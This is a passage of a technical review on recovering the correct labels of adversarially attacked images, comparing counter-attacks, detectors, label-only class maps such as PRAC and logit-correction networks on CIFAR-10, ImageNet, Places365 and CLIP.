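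One likely reason for the gap is that a counter-attack changes the image only enough to change its label, while blurring can remove features of the true class along with the attack. Blurring does have one advantage when the detector wrongly flags a clean image, because the blurred image can keep its correct label.

### How far past the boundary the attacks went

The one-per-class method recovered 53% of CIFAR-10 images in Al-Afandi and Horváth's workshop paper and 65% in their journal version, while this simpler method recovered 91% to 100%. The difference is probably because the attacks in the newer study stopped just past the boundary, where a single counter-attack works best. Checking fewer classes is unlikely to have made the answer more accurate.

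The software suggests that Morimoto and colleagues' attacks stopped soon after the label changed. They used the default settings of *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a library designed to find the smallest change that fools a model. Its version of FGSM searches for the shortest step that changes the label, and its iterative attacks tune their step sizes for the same purpose. The PGD attacks that Al-Afandi and Horváth used were not designed to stop early in this way.

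BIM offers a more direct test because two studies used it differently. Worzyk and Kramer ran BIM with the default settings of another library, CleverHans. Their best counter-attack returned only 22.1% of BIM images to the true class on MNIST, and their averages on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were below 1%. With Foolbox's version of BIM, Morimoto and colleagues recovered more than 99% on all three datasets.

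The two studies nearly agree on CW, which is designed to minimise the change to the image. Worzyk and Kramer's best counter-attacks returned more than 96% of CW images to their true class on every dataset, compared with 99.4% to 100% in the newer study. The studies used different networks, but that would not explain why their results differ so much for one attack and hardly at all for CW.

A later experiment by Morimoto and colleagues, which combined their method with a detector, provides further evidence. They used the set-up from *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021), where FGSM on CIFAR-10 takes a fixed step of 0.05 instead of searching for the shortest one. Of these FGSM images, the detector caught 81.2%, and 63.2% ended up with the right label. The method therefore recovered about 78% of the images it received, down from 99.2% when FGSM stopped at the boundary. It still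 recovered 99.9% of the CW images in the same experiment.

Zhao and colleagues had also used the CLEVER score to estimate how large a change it takes to alter an image's label. On CIFAR-10, clean images scored 0.385 on average, FGSM images 0.274, BIM images 0.033 and CW images 0.0005. The fixed-step FGSM images were thus almost as far from a decision boundary as clean images, and hundreds of times further than CW images.

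The explanation is well supported, although nobody has run both recovery methods on the same images. Trying every class may still work better for images deep inside the adversarial region.

It also means that the rates of 91% to 100% apply to attackers who stop as early as they can, which they have little reason to do. When Zhao and colleagues raised the margin κ in the CW attack from 0 to 8 on MNIST, the attack became only 48% larger, but the number of steps needed to change the label again rose from 1 to about 43.

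### Adding a real detector

The detector in this experiment, which Zhao and colleagues call attack as defence, counts the steps a new attack needs to change the label, so it relies, like the recovery method, on adversarial images being close to the boundary. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at 1.28 standard deviations below the mean step count of 1,000 clean images, which should flag about 10% of clean images.

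Morimoto and colleagues tested a detector on CIFAR-10 that used BIM as its own attack. It falsely flagged 13.4% of clean images and caught 94.0% of attacked images, averaged over FGSM, BIM, JSMA and CW. After an FGSM counter-attack on every flagged image, 88.7% of all attacked images had the right label.

For clean images, the accuracy of the whole system was also 86.6%, the same as the share that passed the detector. The figures match because the method pushes every flagged image until its label changes. If the original label was right, the new one must be wrong, so every false alarm on a correctly classified image becomes an error, however good the counter-attack is.

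How much this matters depends on how common attacks are. Take 1,000 inputs, of which 1% are attacked, and suppose that the classifier labels all the clean images correctly and all the attacked ones wrongly:

| | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 990 | 10 |
| Flagged | 133 | 9 |
| Wrong if the system does nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong with the detector and the counter-attack | 133 | 1 |

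The defended system makes 134 errors and the undefended one makes 10. More than nine in ten of the images that reach the recovery step are clean.

Let *p* be the share of inputs that are attacked, *f* the false-alarm rate and *r* the share of attacked images that end up correct. The defence gains *rp* correct answers and loses *f*(1 − *p*), so it helps only if *p* > *f*/(*f* + *r*). With *f* = 0.134 and *r* = 0.887, it helps only if more than 13.1% of all inputs are attacked.

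Better recovery would hardly lower the break-even point, which would still be 11.8% if every attacked image ended up correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more. Morimoto and colleagues also tested a version of the detector that uses Boundary Attack and flags only 3.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. It misses more attacks, so only 74.1% of attacked images end up correct, but the break-even point falls to 4.6%. For the defence to raise overall accuracy when 1% of inputs are attacked, with *r* still at 0.887, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.9%.

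A designer can move the threshold to trade off missed attacks against false alarms. In a test by Zhao and colleagues on MNIST, moving it from 1.28 to 2 standard deviations below the mean cut false alarms from 7.4% to 2.0%, while detection fell only from 98.7% to 96.2% of attacks. Digits are an easy case; clean and attacked images overlap more on CIFAR-10.

This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. An attacker who tampers with a stop sign presumably wants a harmful error, whereas a false alarm may cause one speed limit to be misread as another. If 1% of images were attacked, the CIFAR-10 system would be worth having if an error on an attacked image were about 15 times as harmful as an error on a clean one. That may well be true for some systems, but the false alarms would still be a daily nuisance, and some would be dangerous.

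### Counter-attacks for vision-language models

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) describes a related, more recent defense that needs no separate detector and does not require the label to change. It protects CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP turns the image and each text into its own list of numbers, called an embedding, and chooses the text whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

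The counter-attack changes the image to move its embedding as far as possible from where it started, without changing any pixel by more than 4/255 of the brightness range. It doesn't refer to any class. In the main tests, it takes two steps, and CLIP then classifies the resulting image as usual.

To avoid counter-attacking clean images, Xing and colleagues first add random noise and measure how far the embedding moves relative to its length. If it moves by 20% or more, they treat the image as clean; otherwise, they continue with the counter-attack. This check serves as a detector, but it flags images that are unusually hard to change, whereas Zhao and colleagues' detector flags those that are unusually easy to change.

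Xing and colleagues called attacked images "falsely stable" because, under a little noise, their embeddings moved less than those of clean images. This seems to contradict the idea that attacked images lie near a class boundary, but the attacks were different. Theirs was a ten-step PGD attack designed to maximize CLIP's error within a fixed limit, so it did not stop when the label changed. They also measured how far the embeddings moved, which is different from distance to a class boundary. Still, a detector tuned to one kind of attack could easily miss the other.

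The counter-attack raised CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets from 2.70% to 39.17% on images attacked by at most 1/255 per pixel, and lowered it from 61.51% to 59.75% on clean images. Adding random noise of the same size as the counter-attack raised accuracy on attacked images to only 3.86%, so the direction of the counter-attack matters. Like the figures for TETRA, these are accuracies over whole test sets, not recovery rates. The attacker knew CLIP's internals but not the defence.

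Stronger attacks of up to 4/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy to 0.09%. Xing and colleagues raised it to 20.63% by using five counter-attack steps instead of two, but accuracy on clean images dropped to 55.99%. The right number of steps depends on the strength of the attack, which a defender usually doesn't know, and too many steps damage the image. Stopping when the label changes avoids this problem, but it turns every false alarm on a correctly classified image into an error.

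On average over the 16 datasets, the gentler defence gains 36.47 percentage points on attacked images and loses 1.76 on clean ones. By the same break-even calculation, it gives a net benefit when more than 4.6% of inputs are attacked. The results vary widely between datasets. On ImageNet, the loss on clean images was 10.3 points and the break-even point is about 22%.

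## A table that leads from adversarial classes back to original classes

PRAC (Prediction Reversal from the Adversarial Class), a method by Li and colleagues, uses neither the flagged image nor the classifier's gradients, both of which counter-attacks need. It looks up the adversarial class in a table compiled from earlier attacks and returns the original class that most often led to it. If the images that an attack turns into "speed limit" were mostly stop signs before, PRAC returns "stop" for every flagged image classified as "speed limit", whatever the image shows.

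A class map is a rule for getting from the adversarial class back to the original or true class. PRAC is a label-only map because it uses only the adversarial class. Recovery takes a single lookup, but the defender first needs a reference set of clean images and the class that the classifier assigned to each one after the same attack.

### Building the table

For each adversarial class *j*, Li and colleagues take the *N*ⱼ reference images that ended up in *j*. They then average the probabilities that the classifier gave each class *k* before the attack:

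*p*ⱼ(*k*) = (1/*D* + Σ *p*(*k* | *x*)) / (1 + *N*ⱼ)

The sum runs over those *N*ⱼ clean images *x*, and *D* is the number of classes. The extra 1/*D* and 1 act like one imaginary image whose probability is spread evenly over all classes. If no reference image ended up in *j*, every class gets 1/*D*. PRAC outputs the class with the highest *p*ⱼ(*k*).

Suppose a classifier has four classes of road sign, and an attack made it label three reference images "speed limit". The numbers below are invented and show the classifier's probabilities for the clean images.

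| | Stop | Yield | Speed limit | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Second image | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Third image | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 1.65 | 1.01 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Table entry, (1/4 + sum)/4 | 0.475 | 0.315 | 0.120 | 0.090 |

PRAC returns "stop". A plain count of original classes would give "yield", which was the original class of two of the three images. The average is highest for "stop" because the classifier's confidence was high for the first image and low for the other two. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so averaging gives more weight to images whose original class was the true class.

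Li and colleagues compared how often each rule placed the right class among the five highest entries. For untargeted FGSM on ResNet-50, their most accurate network for Places365, averaging raised the top-five rate for the true class from 25.32% to 32.82%. It made almost no difference for the original class (37.65% against 37.70%). They report little difference between the rules when only the highest entry is considered. Oddly, the counting rule's rates for the original class are identical to two decimal places on all three networks, so small differences in this comparison deserve little weight.

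The formula does not exclude the adversarial class. Its entry will usually be low, as in the example, and a defender who trusts the detector can skip it.

### Recovery on digits and scenes

On MNIST, Li and colleagues built the table from 60,000 training digits attacked with untargeted FGSM and tested it on 10,000 other digits. PRAC recovered the original class of 40.15% and the true class of 39.80%, compared with 11.1% for a random guess. The attack produced some class changes much more often than others, which the table could exploit. For example, most of the digits that ended up in the tenth class came from the first. Both recovery rates are far below the 99.9% that Morimoto and colleagues' counter-attack reached on digits attacked with FGSM.

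Places365, with its 365 scene classes, is a harder test. Li and colleagues used 50 photographs per scene to build the tables and another 50 per scene to test them, for 18,250 photographs in each set. They tried untargeted FGSM, DeepFool and two targeted versions of FGSM. Random-target FGSM aims at a randomly chosen class other than the original class. Least-likely-class FGSM aims at the class that the classifier considered least probable before the attack.

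These are the results on ResNet-50. The last column gives the share of attacked images that the classifier by itself classified correctly.

| Attack | Original class recovered | Original class in top five | True class recovered | True class in top five | Classifier's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-target FGSM | 0.31% | 1.37% | 0.33% | 1.34% | 0.10% |
| Least-likely-class FGSM | 6.04% | 18.22% | 5.07% | 15.42% | 0.01% |
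| Untargeted FGSM | 16.30% | 37.70% | 12.52% | 32.82% | 16.72% |
| DeepFool | 18.68% | 44.48% | 13.15% | 36.48% | 42.54% |

A random guess would recover the original class 0.27% of the time and include it in a list of five 1.37% of the time. PRAC did no better than chance against attacks with random targets, recovering the original class 0.15% to 0.31% of the time across the three networks. Li and colleagues' text gives 0.10% to 0.17%, but those figures are the classifiers' own accuracies. Against the two untargeted attacks, PRAC recovered the original class about 60 to 70 times as often as chance.

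That accuracy is impressive for a method that doesn't use the image, but an answer that is wrong more than four times in five is not much use in a car. The top-five list may be more useful. Al-Afandi and Horváth's method would need 364 counter-attacks per image on this dataset, and PRAC's list could cut that to five. However, the list would omit the original class more than half the time, and nobody seems to have tried combining the two methods.

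The least-likely-class attack targets the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability on the clean image, so a defender who had that image could predict the adversarial class perfectly. Recovering the original class from the adversarial class is much harder because many kinds of scene share the same least likely class.

### The highest rate a label-only map can reach

Let *P*(*i*, *j*) be the share of attacked images with original class *i* and adversarial class *j*. A label-only map gives one fixed answer *f*(*j*) for each adversarial class, so it is right for a share *P*(*f*(*j*), *j*) of all images in that class. Its recovery rate is the sum of these shares over every *j*. The answer for one adversarial class has no effect on the others, so the best possible map takes the most common original class each time. No label-only map can therefore recover more than

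Σⱼ maxᵢ *P*(*i*, *j*).

*Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) derives this formula for a computer security problem in which someone sees a system's output and gets one guess at its secret input. Recovering an image's true class from its adversarial class closely resembles this problem. Li and colleagues mention that people can also use adversarial changes to hide private content in their photographs from a classifier. In that case, the person who recovers the true class is the intruder.

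An invented example with 100 images from each of three classes shows how the ceiling works:

| Original class | Became "stop" | Became "yield" | Became "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | 20 | 80 |
| Yield | 30 | – | 70 |
| Speed limit | 60 | 40 | – |

The largest numbers in the three columns are 60, 40 and 80, so the best label-only map recovers 180 of the 300 images, or 60%. A random guess between the two remaining classes would recover 50%. The best map never outputs "yield", so it misses every image whose original class was "yield", and the 60% average does not show this.

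With random targets, each original class spreads evenly over the other *D* − 1 classes. If the original classes are equally common, every possible pair has a share of 1/(*D*(*D* − 1)). Adding one share for each of the *D* columns gives 1/(*D* − 1), the same success rate as a random guess among the other classes. More data or a better averaging rule cannot improve it. If some original classes are more common than others, choosing the most common one can improve the rate, but a defender could do that without looking at the adversarial class. Random targets are a standard setting, which Carlini and Wagner use as the "average case" in their evaluations.

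A second limit applies when an attack uses only a few adversarial classes. If the *D* original classes are equally common, each accounts for 1/*D* of the images, so no pair's share can exceed 1/*D*. If the attack also sends every image to one of *m* adversarial classes, the sum has only *m* terms and cannot exceed *m*/*D*. The same limit follows from a result that Braun and colleagues prove, which implies that seeing an output with *m* possible values can multiply the chance of guessing correctly by at most *m*.

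The limit also gives the minimum number of adversarial classes for a given recovery rate. The true classes in Li and colleagues' test set were equally common, and PRAC recovered the true class of 5.07% of the images after the least-likely-class attack. Since 5.07% of the 365 classes is 18.5, that attack must have used at least 19 adversarial classes.

The ceiling is 100% only if the attack sends each original class to a different adversarial class. Li and colleagues don't report the ceiling for their attacks, but the size of their reference sets suggests how close they came to it. Their MNIST table drew on about 6,000 digits per adversarial class, enough to identify the most common original class in nearly every column. The 40% on MNIST is therefore probably close to the best that any label-only map could do against that attack. The Places365 table drew on only about 50 images per adversarial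 class, so a larger reference set might raise the rates somewhat.

### Keeping the classifier's answer

For both untargeted attacks on Places365, the classifier predicted the true class more often than PRAC did. The gap is largest for DeepFool on ResNet-50, where the classifier was correct 42.54% of the time and PRAC 13.15%. Taken at face value, these results mean a defender who wants the true class should ignore the detector and keep the classifier's label.

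The 42.54% almost certainly includes failed attacks. ResNet-50 mislabelled 45.75% of the clean photographs. If every attack had changed the label, the classifier could be right afterwards only on those photographs, and DeepFool would have had to correct 93% of them by accident. But for about a third of them, the true class was not among the classifier's five most likely classes, and DeepFool rarely changes a label to a class ranked that low. It is much more likely that many photographs kept their correct label.

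The two figures also don't seem to cover the same images. If both included failed attacks, simply repeating the adversarial class would give the true class 42.54% of the time, so the best label-only map would do at least that well. A table built from the same mixture of failed and successful attacks would have achieved much of that accuracy, because the most common original class for each adversarial class would often have been that same class. PRAC's 13.15% suggests that Li and colleagues either left failed attacks out of the table and the test or didn't allow the adversarial class as an answer. Their definition of an adversarial example does require the label to have changed.

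The comparison therefore doesn't show that keeping the label beats PRAC once an attack has succeeded. It does show that an attacked image can still be labelled correctly. A detector that recognises traces of an attack will flag such images too, and ruling out the predicted class then rules out the true one, just as it does after a false alarm. This matters most for weak attacks. After the least-likely-class attack, the classifier was right on only 0.01% of the images, so PRAC's 5.07% is a real gain.

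### Why untargeted attacks favour the runner-up

Li and colleagues ranked the classes by probability for each clean image, then checked which class the network assigned after the attack. Untargeted FGSM on ResNet-50 moved 41.10% of images to the second-ranked class and 73.87% to one of the classes ranked second to fifth. If the new class were unrelated to the ranking, only about 1% would have moved to those four classes. On AlexNet, the least accurate of the three networks, the shares were 29.90% and 58.24%.

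DeepFool moved images to the second-ranked class even more often, in 65.79% of cases on ResNet-50 and 73.40% on AlexNet. Every ResNet-50 percentage for DeepFool is a multiple of 1/38, so the row may be based on only a few dozen images.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (Hou, Han and Li, 2022) explains the preference through the gradient that an untargeted attack follows. This gradient is the same weighted sum that steers a counter-attack, but it starts from the clean image, so the most probable wrong classes get the largest weights. If the classifier gives a clean dog photograph an 8% probability of "cat" and 0.1% of "truck", the weight for "cat" is 80 times the weight for "truck".

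A lower-ranked class can be easier to reach than the runner-up, because its boundary can be closer. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) used this to improve an attack by re-ranking possible targets by their estimated distance, with the same linear approximation as DeepFool. The improved attack succeeded on two ImageNet photographs that had withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest scores. A defender who assumed that the original and adversarial classes were always close in the ranking would miss such cases, but a table built from real attacks could include them.

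### Pairs of classes that swap

A strong preference for the runner-up makes the adversarial class easy to predict from the original, but PRAC has to predict the original class from the adversarial one. This works well if attacks tend to turn similar classes into each other. On CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues found that untargeted PGD turned more than 40% of dogs into cats and more than 40% of cats into dogs, so an image flagged as adversarial and classified as a cat was quite likely to have been a dog.

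Such swaps seem to be common, at least on CIFAR-10. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) attacked 19 networks trained to resist attacks. Averaged across the networks, most errors were between a few pairs of classes and were about equally common in both directions. Cats swapped with dogs, cars with trucks, and planes with ships, the last probably because they appear against similar backgrounds. Deer swapped with both frogs and birds, so a flagged "deer" has two likely origins, and a table can list only one.

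The classes that attacked images tend to land in can change. Hou and colleagues trained a classifier to separate similar classes better, and the share of attacked dog images classified as cats fell to 30.6%. Schwinn and colleagues thought existing attacks were weaker because they targeted too few classes, so they added random noise to the network's scores during the attack to make it try more directions. Their attack, which also changed how the loss treats the scores, beat the older ones on all 19 networks. Attackers therefore have a reason to vary their adversarial classes even if they don't know about PRAC.

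Attacked ImageNet images also tend to move to similar classes, but this tendency is less useful for a table there. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, took 19,025 photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly. They attacked these with PGD and CW, using one network at a time, and collected 289,244 attacked images that also fooled another network. The other network put 71.1% of these images in a class it had ranked second to fifth for the clean photograph. Because these attacks were transferred between networks, the share could differ for attacks aimed directly at the classifier in use.

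Of the attacked canine images, 84.6% were classified as another kind of canine, although canines make up only 13% of the classes. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* also reports that untargeted PGD tends to cause errors within the same broad category.

 

That 2021 paper used 20 steps of PGD and a limit of 8/255 per pixel. Its result is only moderately helpful for a table that has to name the exact class. An image flagged as adversarial and classified as "beagle" was probably some other dog, but that still leaves more than a hundred candidates.

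### Attacks that send most images to one class

Some attacks have highly predictable results, but the original class is almost impossible to recover from the adversarial label. A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that these perturbations push most images towards a few "dominant labels". For GoogLeNet, they drew an arrow from each class to the class that most of its images moved to. The arrows formed separate groups, and most arrows in each group pointed to the same label. The paper suggests that the dominant labels occupy large regions of image space.

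*FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) tested a stronger universal perturbation on ImageNet. On VGG16, 93.32% of the attacked images were classified as brain coral, and the five most common classes accounted for 95.95%. The test set has 1,000 equally common true classes, and a table gives only one original class for each adversarial class, so each of those five classes can lead to a correct answer for at most 0.1% of the images, or 0.5% in total. Even if the table recovered the true class of all the remaining 4.05%, it would be correct for at most 4.55% of the images.

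The concentration varies between networks. The most common class received 51.24% of the images on ResNet-50 and 35.18% on AlexNet. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) reports a similar difference for aerial photographs with artificial clouds, which VGG16 tended to label "intersection" and DenseNet121 "sparse residential". Li and colleagues concluded from the similar rates on their three networks that reversibility is a property of the attack and not of the classifier. That may be true of the attacks they tried, but it doesn't seem to be true in general, so a defender should build a separate table for each classifier.

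The favoured classes can also change with the strength of the attack. *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026) attacked ResNet-50 with a small image filter, which computes the change to each pixel from the pixels around it. At a low strength, 39.1% of the successful attacks ended in "window screen". At a higher strength, the most common classes were "swing" (20.1%) and "mountain bike" (10.4%). None of the five most common classes at one strength were among the top five at the other, so a table built at the wrong strength would give little information about most of the images.

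### Attacks that demand a confident answer

An attacker can make PRAC less effective without knowing anything about the table. Li and colleagues had untargeted FGSM continue until the adversarial class reached a minimum probability. They tested this on AlexNet with the Places365 photographs:

| Minimum probability of the adversarial class | Original class recovered | Original class in top five |
|---|---|---|
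| None | 15.80% | 37.34% |
| 0.6 | 10.34% | 24.48% |
| 0.7 | 9.52% | 23.06% |
| 0.8 | 8.77% | 22.23% |
| 0.9 | 8.29% | 21.59% |

Most of the drop occurs when a minimum probability is first required for the adversarial class. Without a minimum, that class had an average probability of 0.48. Li and colleagues believe the attack often cannot make its usual adversarial class much more probable than that, so it switches to another class and the preference for the runner-up weakens. This is plausible and fits the change of favoured classes that Warnecke and Rieck observed, but Li and colleagues don't report which classes the more confident attacks produced. With a minimum of 0.9, PRAC still recovered the original class about 30 times as often as chance.

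All these rates assume that the defender built the table with the same attack that the attacker later uses. Li and colleagues' plots show similar patterns for untargeted FGSM and DeepFool, so a table built from one might partly work for the other, but they did not test this. A defender who doesn't know the attack would have to include several attacks in the reference set. The highest possible recovery rate would then depend on how similar those attacks are in which adversarial classes they tend to produce from each original class.

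A label-only map also discards most of what the classifier computes. After the random-target attack on ResNet-50, PRAC's top five contained the true class for 1.34% of the images, no better than chance, while the classifier's five highest scores contained it for 9.30%. Failed attacks can explain little of that gap, because the classifier's top class was correct for only 0.10% of the images. After the least-likely-class attack, PRAC did better, with 15.42% against 0.70% for the classifier's top five. The highest scores alone are therefore also unreliable, but a map that uses all the scores could learn from the low ones too.

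## A network that corrects the full list of class scores

PRAC gives the same answer for every flagged image with the same adversarial class, but the classifier's other scores can distinguish such images. Suppose the classifier labels two attacked images "speed limit" with a score of 6. In the first image, "stop" scores 5.8 and "yield" scores 1. In the second, those two scores are swapped. A map that uses all the scores can return "stop" for the first image and "yield" for the second.

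The adversarial class is the class with the highest score, so the full list of scores contains everything that a label-only map uses. The best map from scores therefore recovers at least as many images as the best label-only map. The largest fraction of images that a map from scores can recover is the average of maxᵢ *P*(*i* | *s*) over all attacked images, where *P*(*i* | *s*) is the probability that an image with the scores *s* had the original class *i*. Hardly any two images have the same list of scores, so the defender has to train this map and cannot build it by counting.

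*Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2019) trains such a network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The network uses the raw scores, which contain slightly more information than the softmax probabilities. Adding the same number *c* to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor *e*ᶜ cancels out. PGD attacks on 50,000 photographs raised the average score in most cases, and any part of that rise shared by all the classes would be lost in the probabilities.

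### Training the correction network

The training has four steps:

1. Attack each of about 1.3 million training images, and record the classifier's scores for the clean and the attacked version.
2. Draw training examples at random, with a 30% chance of using the clean scores and a 70% chance of using the attacked ones.
3. Feed the 1,000 scores into a network with 10,000 hidden units, which computes 1,000 corrected scores.
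4. Adjust the network's weights to give the true class the highest corrected score, for clean and attacked images alike.

The network takes the classifier's scores *s* and outputs corrected scores *g*(*s*) = *W*₂·max(0, *W*₁*s* + *b*₁) + *b*₂, where *W*₁ and *W*₂ each contain 10 million weights. The classifier is unchanged. Because the network uses only the scores, not the image or any gradients, it could run on a separate machine. It also needs no detector, since it is trained on clean scores too and can leave a clean image's label unchanged. It never formally excludes the adversarial class.

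Under PGD on ResNet-50, the network with a hidden layer recovered the true class of 75.4% of images, compared with 41.9% for a single-layer version. A single layer is linear, so it applies the same weighted sums to clean and attacked scores. A hidden unit outputs zero until its weighted sum passes a threshold, which allows a correction that takes effect only when the scores look attacked. This is a likely reason for the gap, though Li, Xie and colleagues don't test it. Adding more layers lowered accuracy on attacked images.

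### Results on ImageNet

Li, Xie and colleagues trained a separate correction network for each of three classifiers. The PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit on CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies on the full set of 50,000 photographs:

| Classifier | Clean, uncorrected | Clean, corrected | PGD, uncorrected | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.48% | 69.43% | 0.04% | 67.47% |
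| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 73.85% | 0.00% | 72.39% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.47% | 72.20% | 0.01% | 88.29% |

The correction lowers accuracy on clean images by 2 to 4 percentage points. The DenseNet-121 result is very odd, because the corrected answers for attacked images are more accurate than the classifier was on clean ones. Perfectly restoring the classifier's original predictions would have given an accuracy of only 74.47%. The correction network must therefore have correctly classified many images that DenseNet-121 had mislabelled before the attack.

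The same thing seems to have happened on ResNet-50, although the total accuracy doesn't show it. The 75.4% recovery rate comes from 1,000 photographs, one per class, that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly before the attack. If that rate holds for all the photographs it labelled correctly, which make up 76.13% of the full set, they contribute 57.4 points to the corrected accuracy of 72.39%. To account for the other 15 points, the correction network would have to get about 63% of the photographs that ResNet-50 originally mislabelled right.

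The attack itself probably reveals the true class, since an unusually low score could identify it. Untargeted PGD increases the loss −ln *p*ₜ, where *t* is the true class. The derivative of this loss is *p*ₜ − 1 with respect to the true class's score and *p*ₖ with respect to the score of any other class *k*. Once the predicted label has changed, *p*ₜ is close to 0 and the adversarial class's probability is close to 1, so each further step mainly lowers the true class's score and raises the adversarial class's score. This happens even if the classifier misclassified the original image, because the attacker gives PGD the true class.

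Li, Xie and colleagues liken the DenseNet-121 result to "label leaking", in which a classifier trained on attacked images does better on attacked images than on clean ones. Researchers had previously found label leaking only with one-step attacks that use the true label. If it explains much of the recovery, the method should do worse against targeted attacks, which push the classifier towards a chosen class and aren't specifically designed to lower the true class's score. The experiments don't test this because they include only untargeted attacks.

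### Transfer between attacks

The comparison of four attacks on ResNet-50 also used the 1,000 selected photographs. One of them, MIM, is PGD with momentum and no random starting point. Each row of the table shows how well a network trained on one attack did on images from all four, and the last column gives its accuracy on clean images.

| Training attack | PGD images | MIM images | DeepFool images | CW images | Clean images |
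|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4% | 85.7% | 54.5% | 10.3% | 96.5% |
| MIM | 70.3% | 87.8% | 52.7% | 9.1% | 96.3% |
| DeepFool | 0.0% | 0.1% | 76.1% | 19.2% | 97.0% |
| CW | 4.4% | 5.2% | 73.5% | 66.8% | 82.8% |

When the training and test attacks match, the network recovers between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the images. Networks trained on PGD and MIM are nearly interchangeable. Otherwise, recovery depends heavily on which attacks are used for training and testing. A network trained on DeepFool recovers none of the PGD images, and one trained on PGD recovers about a tenth of the CW images.

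The rates for DeepFool and CW are less impressive than they look because both attacks stop close to the boundary, where Morimoto and colleagues' single counter-attack recovered more than 99% of ImageNet photographs without any training. Choosing the class with the second-highest score might also beat 76.1% on DeepFool images, since the original and adversarial classes are almost tied there, but Li, Xie and colleagues don't report that baseline. The 75.4% for PGD is more useful, because single counter-attacks often fail on images deep inside the adversarial region.

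The drop in accuracy on clean images also varies. By the break-even calculation used for counter-attacks, a network trained on PGD gains 75.4 points on attacked images and loses 3.5 on clean ones, so it helps if more than 4.4% of inputs are attacked. A network trained on CW helps only if more than 20.5% are attacked. Putting a detector in front of the network would lower both thresholds, provided it caught most attacks, because clean images it didn't flag would bypass the network.

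The experiments do not show whether a correction network trained for one classifier works on another. There is little reason to expect it to, since two classifiers can give quite different scores to the same image.

### Supporting classes

To find out which scores the network relies on, Li, Xie and colleagues computed *H*ᵢₖ, the rate at which the corrected score of class *i* rises when the input score of class *k* rises. For an attacked image with true class *i*, they then calculated

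*S*ₖ = *H*ᵢₖ − (the average of *H*ₗₖ over all classes *l*).

A large *S*ₖ means that a higher score for class *k* raises the true class's score relative to the rest. The supporting classes are the ten that most often ranked among the top ten by *S*ₖ across the 1,000 photographs.

For PGD, the same few classes kept coming up as the most influential whatever the photograph showed, rather than related classes such as other dogs for "beagle" or other vehicles for "truck". The most prominent was "manhole cover". On average, a high score for it lowered the corrected scores more than a high score for any other class, and this held for all three classifiers.

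Li, Xie and colleagues also tested whether the correction depends on the supporting classes by lowering those classes' scores by 20 and running it again. The correction almost always failed, and very often returned the adversarial class, even for images unrelated to manhole covers. This is much better evidence than the derivatives alone, although a change of 20 is large enough to produce a list of scores unlike any the network saw in training.

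A high score for "manhole cover" can indicate that PGD has altered an image, but not whether the image is of a beagle or a truck. The supporting classes may trigger the correction, while other scores, perhaps including an unusually low one for the true class, determine the corrected class.

For DeepFool images, by contrast, the class with the largest *S*ₖ was always the true class, by a wide margin, because DeepFool leaves its score high. A network trained on DeepFool therefore learns to promote a class that already has a high score. PGD images have no such class, which explains why this network recovers 0.0% of them. A network trained on PGD relies on the supporting classes, and DeepFool raises some of those too, so this network still recovers 54.5% of DeepFool images. For CW images, the most important class was usually the true one and sometimes "manhole cover".

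Li, Xie and colleagues suggest that the overlap between two attacks' supporting classes can predict transfer. They measure it with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 if each class appears equally often for both attacks and 0 if the attacks have no classes in common. The coefficient was 0.966 for PGD and MIM, 0.922 for DeepFool and CW, 0.900 for PGD and DeepFool, and 0.862 for PGD and CW. This order roughly matches how well recovery transfers. However, because the coefficient is the same in both directions, it can't account for differences such as the recovery rate of 54.5% from PGD to DeepFool and 0.0% from DeepFool to PGD.

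### A transition matrix for each image

A transition matrix is another way to write a class map. Its entry *T*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the true class is *j* when the classifier outputs *i*. Researchers who train classifiers on carelessly labelled data use such matrices to correct for common labelling mistakes. Li, Xie and colleagues considered this approach unsuitable for attacks because the adversarial class is often unrelated to the original one.

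Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, get around the objection by computing a new matrix for every image. A second neural network, the transition network, takes in the image and outputs all the entries. The system then multiplies the classifier's probabilities by the matrix:

*P*(true class is *j*) = Σᵢ *P*(classifier outputs *i*) · *T*ᵢⱼ.

Suppose the classifier gives an attacked stop sign probabilities of 15% for "stop", 5% for "yield" and 80% for "speed limit", and the transition network outputs this invented matrix:

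| Classifier's output | True class "stop" | True class "yield" | True class "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Yield | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Speed limit | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

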